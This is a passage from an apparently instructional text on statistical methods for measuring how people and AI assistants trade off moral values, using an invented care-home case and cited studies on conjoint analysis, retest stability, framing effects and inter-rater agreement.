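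Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so solving them doesn't test the model, but another case can. In Mrs Hale's original case, staying meant 2 more units of autonomy and 1 fewer of wellbeing. The fitted weights give S = 2.74 and predict that 94% of the nurses would tell her to stay. If only 75% did, the model would be missing something. In practice there are many more cases than weights, and software searches for the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

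### What the model assumes

The logit model adds up the separate contributions of each value. A unit of autonomy contributes 1.90 however much danger Mrs Hale is in, and two units contribute twice as much. Some people don't reason this way. A nurse might believe that nobody who understands the risks should ever be moved against their will. No amount of wellbeing would change this nurse's answer, so she has no exchange rate between wellbeing and autonomy. The software would still return a large weight for autonomy, which wrongly implies that enough danger would change her answer.

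The coding of the tags also assumes that going from "violates" to "neutral" counts for as much as going from "neutral" to "promotes". People may object much more to overriding Mrs Hale's wishes than to missing a chance to support them. An evaluator can check for this by giving the two steps separate weights, and can check additivity by adding a term for autonomy multiplied by wellbeing. If the larger model predicts new cases better, the simple sum was inadequate. However, each extra term requires more answers to estimate.

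The model also assumes that the same weights apply in every case. Yao and colleagues found changes of emphasis between legal and personal questions, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Suppose a panel has an exchange rate of 3 in end-of-life cases and 0.6 in psychiatric emergencies. A single rate fitted to all the cases would fall between the two and describe neither kind of case. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure how priorities vary with clinical context. One of their alternative models gives each case its own adjustment, shared by everyone who answers it. This adjustment can account for a pull towards one option that the tags don't explain, but the weights stay the same from case to case.

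In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested a looser assumption on 39 language models: that a model's choices fit some stable set of preferences, additive or not. He used five moral questions, including whether it is acceptable to restrict individual autonomy to improve society's welfare. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose among 100 combinations of answers to all five. The combinations changed from round to round, so a model might have to move away from its preferred answer to one question to get closer on another. A model with stable preferences should not favour one combination over another in some rounds and contradict that preference in others.

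Seror compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the random sets, when about two would be expected to be by chance. He also fitted weights to the models' answers but warned that the inconsistency limits what the weights mean. His test may be too harsh, because a menu of 100 combinations can leave out the one a consistent model would have chosen. Most of the models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, an evaluator can fit weights to any set of answers, even random ones, and so should check consistency before interpreting the weights.

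### Scale and priority

If a health assistant's weights are both three times the nurses', its choices will be more lopsided than theirs, but it will trade autonomy for wellbeing at the same rate.

| | Nurses | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy weight | 1.90 | 5.69 |
| Wellbeing weight | 1.05 | 3.14 |
| Exchange rate | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Recommends staying, milder case | 70% | 93% |
| Recommends staying, harsher case | 45% | 35% |

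The assistant has the same priorities as the nurses but is more decisive. An evaluator who saw only the milder case would wrongly conclude that the assistant cares more about autonomy than the nurses do, and one who saw only the harsher case would wrongly conclude that it cares more about wellbeing.

This happens because the logit model measures weights relative to the randomness in the choices. It doesn't estimate that randomness separately, so if the random parts were a third as large, every weight would be three times as large. In a group, disagreement among the members shrinks the weights in much the same way. The assistant's autonomy weight of 5.69 therefore can't be compared directly with the nurses' 1.90, but the exchange rates can be compared, because dividing one weight by another cancels the common scale. Decisiveness also matters, because it determines how many people in Mrs Hale's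 position get the less common advice, but it should be reported separately.

#### When the answer never changes

A more extreme assistant might recommend staying every time in the milder case and moving every time in the harsher one. Weights of 1.5 for autonomy and 1 for wellbeing would favour the option the assistant chose in both cases, but would give it only a 62% chance. Weights ten times as large would raise that to 99%, and even larger ones would fit better. In this situation, which statisticians call separation, no set of weights is best, and the estimates keep growing until the software stops or gives a warning.

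The answers still show that the exchange rate is between 1 and 2, but not where in that range it lies. A common remedy, Firth's method, adds a penalty that keeps the weights finite. An exchange rate calculated from those weights will look precise, but it depends partly on the penalty.

Separation was not a problem for VALUEPRISM. Chandak and colleagues refitted their weights with Firth's method and the results barely changed, although most of the models had given the same answer every time in most cases. Consistent answers cause separation only if a single set of weights predicts the favoured option correctly in every case, and apparently none did. Small weights can therefore mean either that a model gives different answers to the same case or that it answers consistently on some basis the four values don't capture, and repeating each case shows which.

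#### Weights that sum to one

Researchers often convert weights into shares that sum to one, which are easier to compare and chart. Dividing each weight by the total works if no weight is negative, and it gives autonomy a 64% share for both the nurses and the assistant. But fitted weights are sometimes negative, and weights of 2 and −0.5, for example, would give shares of 133% and −33%.

Chandak and colleagues use a formula called softmax, which always produces positive shares. It divides each weight by a constant, the temperature, raises e to the power of each result, and divides each answer by their total. But softmax depends on the difference between weights, not their ratio, and tripling both weights triples the difference. At a temperature of 1, autonomy's share would be 70% for the nurses and 93% for the assistant. At VALUEPRISM's temperature of 0.262, the shares would be 96% and over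 99.9%. A reader would conclude that the assistant gives almost no importance to wellbeing, even though its exchange rate is the same as the nurses'.

Chandak and colleagues chose that temperature because it best recovered the known weights of 500 simulated decision-makers. Each simulated decision-maker's weights summed to 1, whereas the nurses' sum to 2.95 and the assistant's to 8.83, so the simulation didn't test the formula on decision-makers whose weights are larger overall. Some of the differences between VALUEPRISM's profiles may be differences in decisiveness.

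### Ranking values with the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers who only want to rank values often use the Bradley–Terry model. It treats each dilemma as a contest between two values and gives each value a strength. The log-odds that one value wins equal its strength minus the other's.

Suppose autonomy is chosen over wellbeing 70% of the time (odds of 2.33), and wellbeing is chosen over family harmony 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). Adding strength differences is the same as multiplying odds, so the model predicts odds of 3.5, or a 78% chance, that autonomy is chosen over family harmony. The model can therefore rank values that were never directly compared. If a direct comparison of autonomy and family harmony splits evenly instead, the three values don't fit on a single scale.

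Bradley–Terry is the logit model for cases in which one value scores +1 and the other −1. Answers to these cases depend only on the difference between the two strengths, so the evaluator can't estimate an exchange rate from them. Strengths of 1.90 and 1.05 predict that autonomy wins 70% of the time, but so do 0.85 and 0, or 10.85 and 10. To find the nurses' exchange rate, the evaluator needed the harsher case, in which the amounts at stake were unequal.

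A simpler method is to count how often a model chooses each value over the others. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. They grouped these values into four broad ones and had three language models choose an option in each dilemma. To score a value, they calculated how often a model chose it over each of the other three, then averaged the three rates. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

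Comparing values by their average win rate against all the others is fair when there are only four values and every pair occurs often. With dozens of values, some would be compared mostly with values that are rarely chosen, and would score too highly. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. Neither method accounts for how much of each value is at stake. If people asking for advice tend to describe a dream job on one side and a slightly disappointed friend on the other, even an adviser who cares more about friendship will often choose growth.

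### The Moral Machine and average effects

Political scientists usually analyse conjoint experiments by estimating the average marginal component effect (AMCE) rather than weights. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced this measure. The AMCE is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes, averaged over all the combinations of other attributes in the experiment. If the attributes are assigned at random, researchers can estimate it by comparing simple averages, without assuming that values add up or that choices follow a logit curve.

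The Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars reported its results this way. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) describes the design, in which a car's brakes fail and the respondent decides who will die. In one scenario, the car can drive on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside.

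The scenarios varied nine factors, partly at random: whether the potential victims were people or pets, their number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether sparing them required the car to swerve.

Awad and colleagues published the human results in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also tended to favour those crossing legally, those of higher status and the physically fit. They mildly preferred sparing women over men and pedestrians over passengers. So many answers leave very little random error, but the respondents were volunteers who came to a website, so the averages may not represent the population of any country.

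An AMCE differs from a weight because, as de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai emphasise, it also depends on how the other attributes are distributed across the experiment's cases. With the nurses' weights, raising the wellbeing cost of staying from 1 unit to 2 lowers support for staying by 25 percentage points when the autonomy gain is 1. When the autonomy gain is 2, support drops by only about 10 points, from 94% to 84%, because the decision is less close. The average effect is about 17 points if the two kinds of case are equally common, but about 11 if nine cases in ten have the larger autonomy gain, even though the nurses' weights are the same.

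AMCEs also grow with decisiveness, as raw weights do, which may be part of why Takemoto found language models "more uncompromising" than people. *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (2023) notes that an AMCE can miss interactions. If having a daughter nearby made nurses favour staying when she was willing to help and moving when she was exhausted, the two effects could cancel out in the AMCE, and her presence would appear not to matter.

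Comparing AMCEs between groups is also difficult because each effect is measured from a baseline. Suppose nurses and care-home managers choose between arrangements that differ in who makes the final decision. The invented figures show how often each group picks each kind of arrangement.

| Who decides | Nurses | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hale | 60% | 50% |
| Her daughter | 45% | 35% |
| Her doctor | 45% | 65% |

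Letting Mrs Hale decide has an effect of +15 points in both groups when measured against letting the daughter decide, so the groups appear to agree. When measured against letting the doctor decide, the effect is +15 for the nurses and −15 for the managers. The percentages in the table, called marginal means, don't depend on a baseline, so they avoid this problem. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study in which 14,239 people each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, uses marginal means as its main measure partly for this reason. An evaluator comparing an assistant with several groups of people should also use them.

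### When the average goes against the majority

An AMCE can be positive when most people would rather not have the attribute. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) prove in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that this can happen even if every respondent is perfectly consistent.

Imagine five people compare care homes for Mrs Hale. The homes differ in whether a nurse is on duty at night and whether residents can lock their doors. Three people care mainly about the nurse and, when homes are the same on that, mildly prefer no locks so that staff can get in. The other two care mainly about locks.

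| Rank | Three people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse, no locks | Nurse, locks |
| 2 | Nurse, locks | No nurse, locks |
| 3 | No nurse, no locks | Nurse, no locks |
| 4 | No nurse, locks | No nurse, no locks |

Each person compares every home with the other three. For each of the three people, the two homes with locks win 2 comparisons in total, and the two without win 4. For each of the other two people, the homes with locks win 5 and those without win 1. Across all five people, homes with locks win 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 16 of their 30 comparisons (53%), and homes without locks win 14 of theirs (47%). Locks therefore have a positive effect of about 7 points. But if two homes differed only in their locks, the group would vote three to two for the one without.

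The two people who want locks outweigh the other three because they will give up the night nurse to get locks, whereas the other three consider locks only when the options are otherwise tied. Fitting a logit model to everyone's choices together would also give locks a positive weight in this example, and Abramson and colleagues report that the problem persists even when researchers impose a model of voting.

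Defenders of the AMCE accept the mathematics but argue that a measure of choice should reflect how strongly people feel. Nearly all right-handed voters might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, but this preference would hardly affect an election because they care far more about other things. An AMCE near zero would correctly describe that small effect. The defenders also show that an AMCE equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's vote share, provided the experiment resembles the election. Other methodologists object that most researchers who run conjoint experiments want to know what respondents prefer, not to predict vote shares.

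Both sides are right about different claims. The AMCE is suitable for measuring how much locks affect the average recommendation. To show that most people would give Mrs Hale a lock, an evaluator needs cases that differ only in the lock and a count of the people who choose it. Ordinary conjoint data rarely allow such a count, because each person sees too few of the possible comparisons. Abramson and colleagues partly solve this with a method for calculating upper and lower limits on the share of people who prefer an attribute.

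### How many cases are needed

The nurses' weights are less certain than two decimal places suggest. With a hundred answers to each case, treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is 0.95 to 2.84 for the autonomy weight and 0.47 to 1.63 for the wellbeing weight. The exchange rate is more certain, at roughly 1.5 to 2.3, because the two weights tend to be overestimated or underestimated together. With twenty-five nurses and the same percentages, the interval for the wellbeing weight would include zero, and a very high exchange rate would be consistent with the answers. More cases would narrow these intervals, since the answers to all of them are used to estimate the same weights.

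Estimating one person's weights is harder because each case usually gives only one yes-or-no answer. Each of the 25 physicians in the VALUEPRISM panel answered fifty cases, and Chandak and colleagues tested whether each physician's answers were compatible with equal weights for all four principles. They could rule out equal weights for only 11 of the 25. The other 14 may really have weighed the principles about equally, or fifty answers may have been too few to show their priorities.

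The same test ruled out equal weights for ten of the twelve language models, with each model's ten answers to a case counted as ten observations. But ten identical answers from a model reveal little more about its values than a single answer reveals about a physician's. An evaluator learns more about a very consistent model from new cases than from repetitions.

The new cases also have to involve different amounts of each value. When scores run from −2 to +2 and only two values conflict, the loss in wellbeing can only be half the gain in autonomy, equal to it or double it. If a model always follows its exchange rate, its choices will show only whether the rate is below one half, between one half and 1, between 1 and 2, or above 2. More cases with the same scores won't narrow the range, so the evaluator needs a finer scale or conflicts among more values.

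If two values always rise and fall together, an evaluator can't estimate their weights separately, however many answers there are. Suppose that whenever staying lowers Mrs Hale's wellbeing by one unit, it also lowers her daughter's peace of mind by one unit. From the nurses' answers, the evaluator can then learn only that the two weights add up to 1.05. Any split of that total would fit the answers equally well, including one that gives all of it to a single value. Leaving the daughter's peace of mind off the list of values would only hide the problem. If the two scores are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the evaluator can separate the weights but needs more cases. At a correlation of 0.9, it takes roughly five times as many as with uncorrelated scores to reach the same precision.

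Keswani and colleagues could largely avoid this problem because their patients were lists of features. They drew most features independently and at random, and gave each person 60 comparisons per session over at least three sessions. Values are harder to vary independently in written dilemmas because they tend to go together in real situations. In one VALUEPRISM case, holding a psychiatric patient against their will promotes both doing good and avoiding harm, and violates both autonomy and justice. Someone who chooses the hold shows that the first pair outweighs the second, but not which value in each pair mattered. Of the 50 cases, only 11 involve two values, while 21 involve three and 18 involve all four.

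Before recruiting anyone, an evaluator can look for these problems by checking the correlations among the scores, and can reduce them by writing cases in which considerations that usually favour the same option favour different ones. For example, Mrs Hale might be safer at home because the care home has a flu outbreak, while her daughter would still worry less if her mother moved. The evaluator can then simulate people with known weights, generate their answers and see whether the method recovers the weights. Chandak and colleagues did this with good results, but they gave each simulated decision-maker 100 answers per case. A simulation to test what can be learned about a single physician should use one answer per case, because that is all each physician gave.

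## Testing whether people give the same answer twice

Each physician on the VALUEPRISM panel answered each case once, so their answers don't show whether they would choose the same way a week later. To find out, an evaluator has to measure retest stability, which is how often a person gives the same answer when shown the same case again.

### Retests

The largest retest of this kind is Keswani and colleagues' study of choices between kidney patients. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three of the five planned sessions and passed the attention checks. Sessions were about two days apart. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' sides at random and listed their features in a new order, which made the repeats harder to recognise.

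The repeated comparisons differed in how many trade-offs they contained. In the easiest two, seven features favoured one patient and a single feature favoured the other. In a harder one, the first patient did not drink and had no criminal record, but was obese and had no children. The second was of normal weight and had three children, but had one drink a day and had committed two violent crimes.

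On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison contained more trade-offs. The 20% figure shows less consistency than it seems to, because a person's usual answer is defined as the one they gave more often. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from it only 34% of the time, on average, over six showings.

Two earlier, smaller studies found much the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, questioned people in up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed answers from 19 participants in one study and 52 in the other. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three comparisons where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time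 on all the repeated comparisons.

The amount of information doesn't explain the difference, because in one of the uncontroversial comparisons the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial ones. People changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. This is a problem for evaluators, because close decisions are also the most informative. Mrs Hale's night on the floor distinguished Dana from Lewis because it made the decision close.

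The logit model predicts this pattern. In the original case, Dana has an 88% chance of saying "stay", so she would give the same answer twice 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). Lewis has a 62% chance, so he would do so only 53% of the time. But these predictions assume that the random part of each option's worth is drawn anew each time. If Lewis gave the same answer nine times out of ten, most of his apparent randomness would come from something the tags leave out.

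These studies lasted two weeks at most, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. The participants were also lay people with nothing at stake, so clinicians might answer more consistently.

### Whether the weights drift

People can reverse individual answers while keeping the same priorities. To test whether priorities changed too, Keswani and colleagues fitted separate weights to each person's answers in each session. They used each set of weights to predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often the predictions from two sessions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

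Boerstler and colleagues ran a similar analysis and found that predictions from two sessions of the same person agreed about 80% of the time. Even a perfectly consistent person would show some disagreement, because sixty answers give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. As a control, the researchers simulated a decision-maker who always applied the same rules in the same order, starting with time on the waiting list. Predictions from that decision-maker's sessions agreed 88% to 89% of the time.

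Occasional mistakes could produce the gap between 80% and 88% even if people's weights stayed constant, because a simulated person makes none. The small correlation with time is better evidence that the weights drift, because a constant rate of mistakes would reduce agreement equally for sessions two days apart and sessions eight days apart.

Boerstler and colleagues also compared the predictions of models fitted to different people. These agreed 73% to 75% of the time, only about six points below the figure for one person's separate sessions. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the researchers fitted the between-person models to all of each person's sessions, and weights estimated from more answers contain less error.

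Stability also differs a lot from person to person. Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted weights. Of these participants, 147 were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. The stable group relied more and more on their single most important feature, while the unstable group kept using many features and changing how much each one counted. Models trained to predict individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group.

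### Reflection or noise

A nurse who answers "stay" for Mrs Hale in March and "move" in April may have thought harder about the case, or she may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average, or neither. They argue that it should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention.

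People who come to rely on one feature may be saving effort, or they may have worked out what matters most to them, and the same choices fit both explanations. Boerstler and colleagues add that people may be indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick a different one each day without changing their mind, though the researchers point out that the choice still matters to the patients.

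Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about allocating kidneys, using two comparisons on which Boerstler's participants had often wavered. While explaining themselves, four changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. That looks like reflection, since the interviewee had found a new reason.

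Six interviewees were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their judgements. This suggests that answers may vary because people imagine missing details differently each time, as well as because of reflection or fatigue. A nurse may picture Mrs Hale in a house with steep stairs on Monday and in a bungalow on Thursday, and give different answers even though the nurse's priorities haven't changed. The evaluator can prevent this by describing the house.

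Some existing evidence counts against carelessness as the explanation for reversals. In Boerstler's larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated comparisons they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks caused few of the reversals. Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual answer (for one comparison, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). The extra time is more consistent with closely balanced options than with haste, although distraction also slows people down.

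The order of the answers also helps distinguish a real change of mind from random wavering. Suppose a nurse sees the same case six times and says "stay" three times and "move" three times. If she changed her mind once and for good, all her answers of one kind come before all those of the other. Only 2 of the 20 possible orders fit that pattern, so random wavering is unlikely to produce it. One such nurse is weak evidence of real change, but a panel in which half of the respondents who gave both answers switched only once would be strong evidence.

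An evaluator can also compare reversals within a session with reversals between sessions. Few people change their values in twenty minutes, so reversals within a session mostly measure noise. If reversals are more common between sessions, the difference may reflect real changes in values. A real change should also affect answers to related cases. For example, if a nurse has come to give more weight to autonomy, her answers to other cases about autonomy should shift in the same direction.

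Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why people change their answers, and they call for data on people's reasons. The simplest way to collect it is to show the nurse both of her answers and ask which one she stands by. This should wait until she has finished the repeated cases, because the interviews show that explaining a view can change it.

### Wording

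A person can give the same answer on a retest and still be influenced by the wording. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording, order or presentation while the substance stays the same. If every nurse reads the same slanted description of Mrs Hale twice, the slant affects both answers, so the retest doesn't detect it.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of wording changing people's choices in 1981. They asked participants to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second,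 there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the certain option.

In Mrs Hale's case, the evaluator could write that 80 in 100 people like her get through a year at home without a serious fall, or that 20 in 100 have one. If people's answers change when the wording switches between good and bad outcomes, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) call the change a valence framing effect in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral questions. They explain that some take these effects as a reason to doubt that moral judgements are reliable at all. A narrower lesson for an evaluator is that a percentage from one wording describes only the answers to that wording.

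The disease problem is an extreme case, and other changes of presentation have smaller effects. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 97 effects from 46 samples, with 9,672 participants, and found that people lean slightly more towards the utilitarian answer, such as sacrificing one person to save several, when they judge a moral problem in a foreign language. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which would turn an even split into roughly 59 to 41 if judgements follow a bell curve.

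The effect of answering in a second language was 0.32 in dilemmas where the harm is personal, such as pushing someone to their death. In impersonal dilemmas and everyday moral judgements, it was about 0.1 and not reliably different from zero. An evaluator with an international panel should therefore record which members are answering in a second language, particularly if the cases involve using physical force on a patient.

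The answer format also mattered. In the impersonal dilemmas, Zhu and colleagues found an effect of 0.27 when people answered on a scale of several points but only 0.05 when they chose between two answers. One explanation is that a small shift in opinion changes a forced choice only if the person was already close to switching, whereas a rating can register any shift. A quick rating of how close each decision was could therefore reveal wording effects that don't show up in the choices.

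### The options on offer

The options people are given can influence their answers, just as wording can. The Moral Machine's results suggested that the public wants self-driving cars to favour women over men and the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the format had created this apparent preference because respondents had no option to treat both groups equally. When Bigman and Gray added that option, many people chose it.

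Awad and colleagues replied that the wording itself made the new option more attractive, because few people like to reject a choice described as treating others "equally". When Bigman and Gray used a less favourable wording in their second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also pointed to an unpublished part of the Moral Machine, in which volunteers set a slider for each of the nine factors and didn't see the word "equally".

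Both objections hold. Respondents who have to choose between a man and a woman can't show that they consider sex irrelevant, so a slight lean in the totals could come from people who barely care. But a drop of 16 to 27 points shows that the share who want equality isn't fixed either. Paulo and Bigman also point out that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways. It might mean that the car ignores who the victims are, or that it gives each the same chance of survival. They prefer the concept of impartiality.

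VALUEPRISM's cases rule out compromises, as does the revised version of Mrs Hale's. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when compromises are allowed. They started with 307 two-option dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. They added two options to each, a compromise that kept something from both sides and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the original options had ignored. Five people judged each four-option version.

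People chose one of the added options 60% of the time when humans had written them and 62% when GPT-5 had, and they chose compromises more often than reframed options. Two of the four options were new, so people choosing at random would have picked a new one half the time. People therefore liked the new options only somewhat more than the original ones. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, people rarely chose either kind of added option, which suggests that they may be less willing to compromise over a risk like Mrs Hale's.

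The added options also changed which values people appeared to favour. Choi and colleagues had a language model label the values behind each chosen option. In the dilemmas for AI systems, freedom's share of people's choices rose by 4.5 percentage points when the new options were available, and justice's share fell by 3.9 points. These shifts are small and depend on how the model labelled the options.

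Who writes the options can distort a comparison between people and AI systems. On average, fifteen language models chose the added options 41% of the time when humans had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had, although people's choices hardly differed. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so their content may explain part of this gap. But an evaluator who lets a language model write the compromises could easily conclude that the AI systems being tested have different values from people when they only prefer that model's writing.

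A new option can also make it look as if people have changed their priorities when they haven't. Suppose 70 of 100 nurses tell Mrs Hale to stay and 30 tell her to move, and the evaluator then adds a month's trial in the care home. In the usual extension of the logit model to three options, the trial takes supporters from both sides in proportion, so if 40 nurses choose it, 42 should still say "stay" and 18 "move". But the trial might appeal mainly to nurses who had said "stay" with misgivings. If 35 of the 40 come from that side, 35 nurses still say "stay" and 25 "move". The majority for staying looks much weaker, though no nurse has switched from staying to moving. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator should give the same people both versions and count the individual switches.

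### What noise does to agreement

Even random slips that favour neither side make people look more divided than they are. Suppose Dana has a settled view on every case, but each of her answers has an 11.3% chance of departing from it. She gives the same answer twice if neither answer departs or if both do:

0.887² + 0.113² = 0.80

Her retest agreement is 80%, which corresponds to an error rate of 11.3% per answer. That is comparable with the 6% to 20% in the kidney study, which counted how often people departed from their usual answer. If those figures were true error rates, retest agreement would range from 89% down to 68%.

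Now suppose Dana and Lewis truly agree on 80% of the cases and both slip at this rate. When they truly agree, their answers match if neither slips or both do, which again happens 80% of the time. When they truly disagree, their answers match only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 20% of the time. Overall, they appear to agree on

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

or 68% of cases. The 12 missing points are noise, but an evaluator with one answer per case would report them as a difference in values. The same slips also limit any attempt to predict Dana: a system that knew all her settled views would still match only 88.7% of her answers.

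The calculation can run backwards. If R is retest agreement and A is the observed agreement between two people, their true agreement is

(A + R − 1) / (2R − 1)

With A = 0.68 and R = 0.80, this gives 0.48 / 0.60, or 80%.

### Correcting for unreliable answers

Political scientists have developed a correction of this kind for conjoint surveys. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight prominent studies in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. They reproduced the published results closely, but found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random. King (2025), a co-author, reported in a lecture of the same title that the evidence came from more than 13 surveys, with 9,472 respondents and 137,785 answers.

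The correction for measurement error needs only one repeated question per respondent. The answers to that question provide an estimate of reliability, which the software, *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, uses to adjust both marginal means and average marginal component effects (AMCEs). King proposes estimating reliability by extrapolation for existing surveys without a repeated question.

The arithmetic for Dana and Lewis shows why an adjustment is possible. If a share p of a panel truly favours staying and each answer flips with probability e, the observed share is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives

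p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

Noise moves every percentage towards 50, and the correction reverses this. With e at 11.3%, the nurses' 70% for staying in the milder case becomes 76%, and their 45% in the harsher case becomes 44%. An AMCE is a difference between two percentages, so e cancels in the subtraction and the correction just divides the effect by 1 − 2e. An observed effect of 15 points becomes about 19.

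The correction raises the nurses' autonomy weight from 1.90 to 2.55 and their wellbeing weight from 1.05 to 1.40, but their exchange rate is still 1.81. Noise here lowers both weights, much like low decisiveness does. The correction therefore matters most when an evaluator compares percentages or raw weights, especially when the panel sometimes changes its answers to repeated questions and the assistant never does.

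This formula assumes that every answer is equally likely to flip, but in the kidney studies people departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time on controversial comparisons and 1% or less on uncontroversial ones. If an evaluator estimates e at 14% by repeating only a controversial case, then applies it to a case on which 99% of the panel agreed, the corrected share is an impossible 118%. In a survey with randomly generated profiles, each respondent can repeat a different comparison, so the estimate is at least an average over easy and hard ones. With hand-written dilemmas, the estimate depends on which case the evaluator repeats.

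Correcting for inconsistent answers is also harder when some people are less reliable than others. Suppose a quarter of the panel guess on every case and the rest never make mistakes. If letting Mrs Hale decide has an effect of 20 points among the careful members, the effect across the whole panel is 15. Retest agreement for the whole panel is 87.5%, and a correction that uses this figure and treats everyone as slightly unreliable raises the effect to only 17. Identifying the guessers would work better.

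Memory also causes error. A respondent who recognises a case and repeats the earlier answer to be consistent looks more reliable than they are, which makes the correction for unreliability too small. Repeating the question does not detect framing effects at all, because a nurse who is influenced by an alarming description will be influenced by it both times.

The correction also assumes that people have a settled view and that any inconsistency in their answers is error. If a nurse changed her mind after reflection, the formula counts the change as an error, and the corrected figure describes an opinion she may no longer hold. If she has no view and guesses, her retest agreement is 50% and the formula divides by zero, so the correction can't fix the results of a panel whose agreement is close to 50%.

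### Building the checks into the panel

An evaluator setting up a panel for Mrs Hale's assistant could give each member fifty cases and repeat ten of them two weeks later. The ten should range from easy cases to close calls, since reliability on one kind is a poor guide to reliability on the other. Repeating two or three of the ten within the first session as well would give a separate estimate of short-term noise.

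If 25 members each answer ten questions twice, the evaluator has 250 pairs of answers. If the panel's retest agreement is 80%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because some people waver more than others. For one member, with only ten pairs, it is about 25 points. The evaluator can use these answers to estimate the panel's reliability, but not to certify Dana or exclude Lewis.

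The evaluator should randomize the order of the two options, both between members and between repeats. At least some cases also need a second wording with the same facts, and the evaluator should assign the wordings at random. If each member sees only one wording, comparing the two groups shows whether the wording shifts the panel's answers overall. Showing some members the other wording later also reveals how often individuals reverse their answers. The evaluator can then compare their reversal rate with that of members who saw the same wording twice, and count only the excess as a framing effect.

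The results for each wording should appear separately. Here are some invented ones for the nurses:

| Description of the risk at home | Milder case, "stay" | Harsher case, "stay" | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people have a serious fall | 70% | 45% | 1.8 |
| How many people avoid one | 78% | 55% | 2.2 |

The evaluator should report both rates rather than their average, along with the sampling error of each and the retest agreement for each case. If the assistant's exchange rate were 2.1, an evaluator who used only the first description might report that the assistant overvalued autonomy, while one who used only the second might report that it undervalued it.

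## Measuring how far people disagree with one another

Suppose Dana and Lewis each answer 100 cases like Mrs Hale's and give the same answer to 68. Their raw agreement is 68%. Raw agreement is the simplest measure of inter-rater agreement, which is how often different people give the same answer to the same case. It is hard to interpret on its own, because two people who answered by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

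### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares two people and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. These are the nurses' answers:

| | Lewis: stay | Lewis: move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: stay | 39 | 21 | 60 |
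| Dana: move | 11 | 29 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Dana says "stay" in 60% of cases and Lewis in 50%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "stay" in 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of cases and both would say "move" in 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

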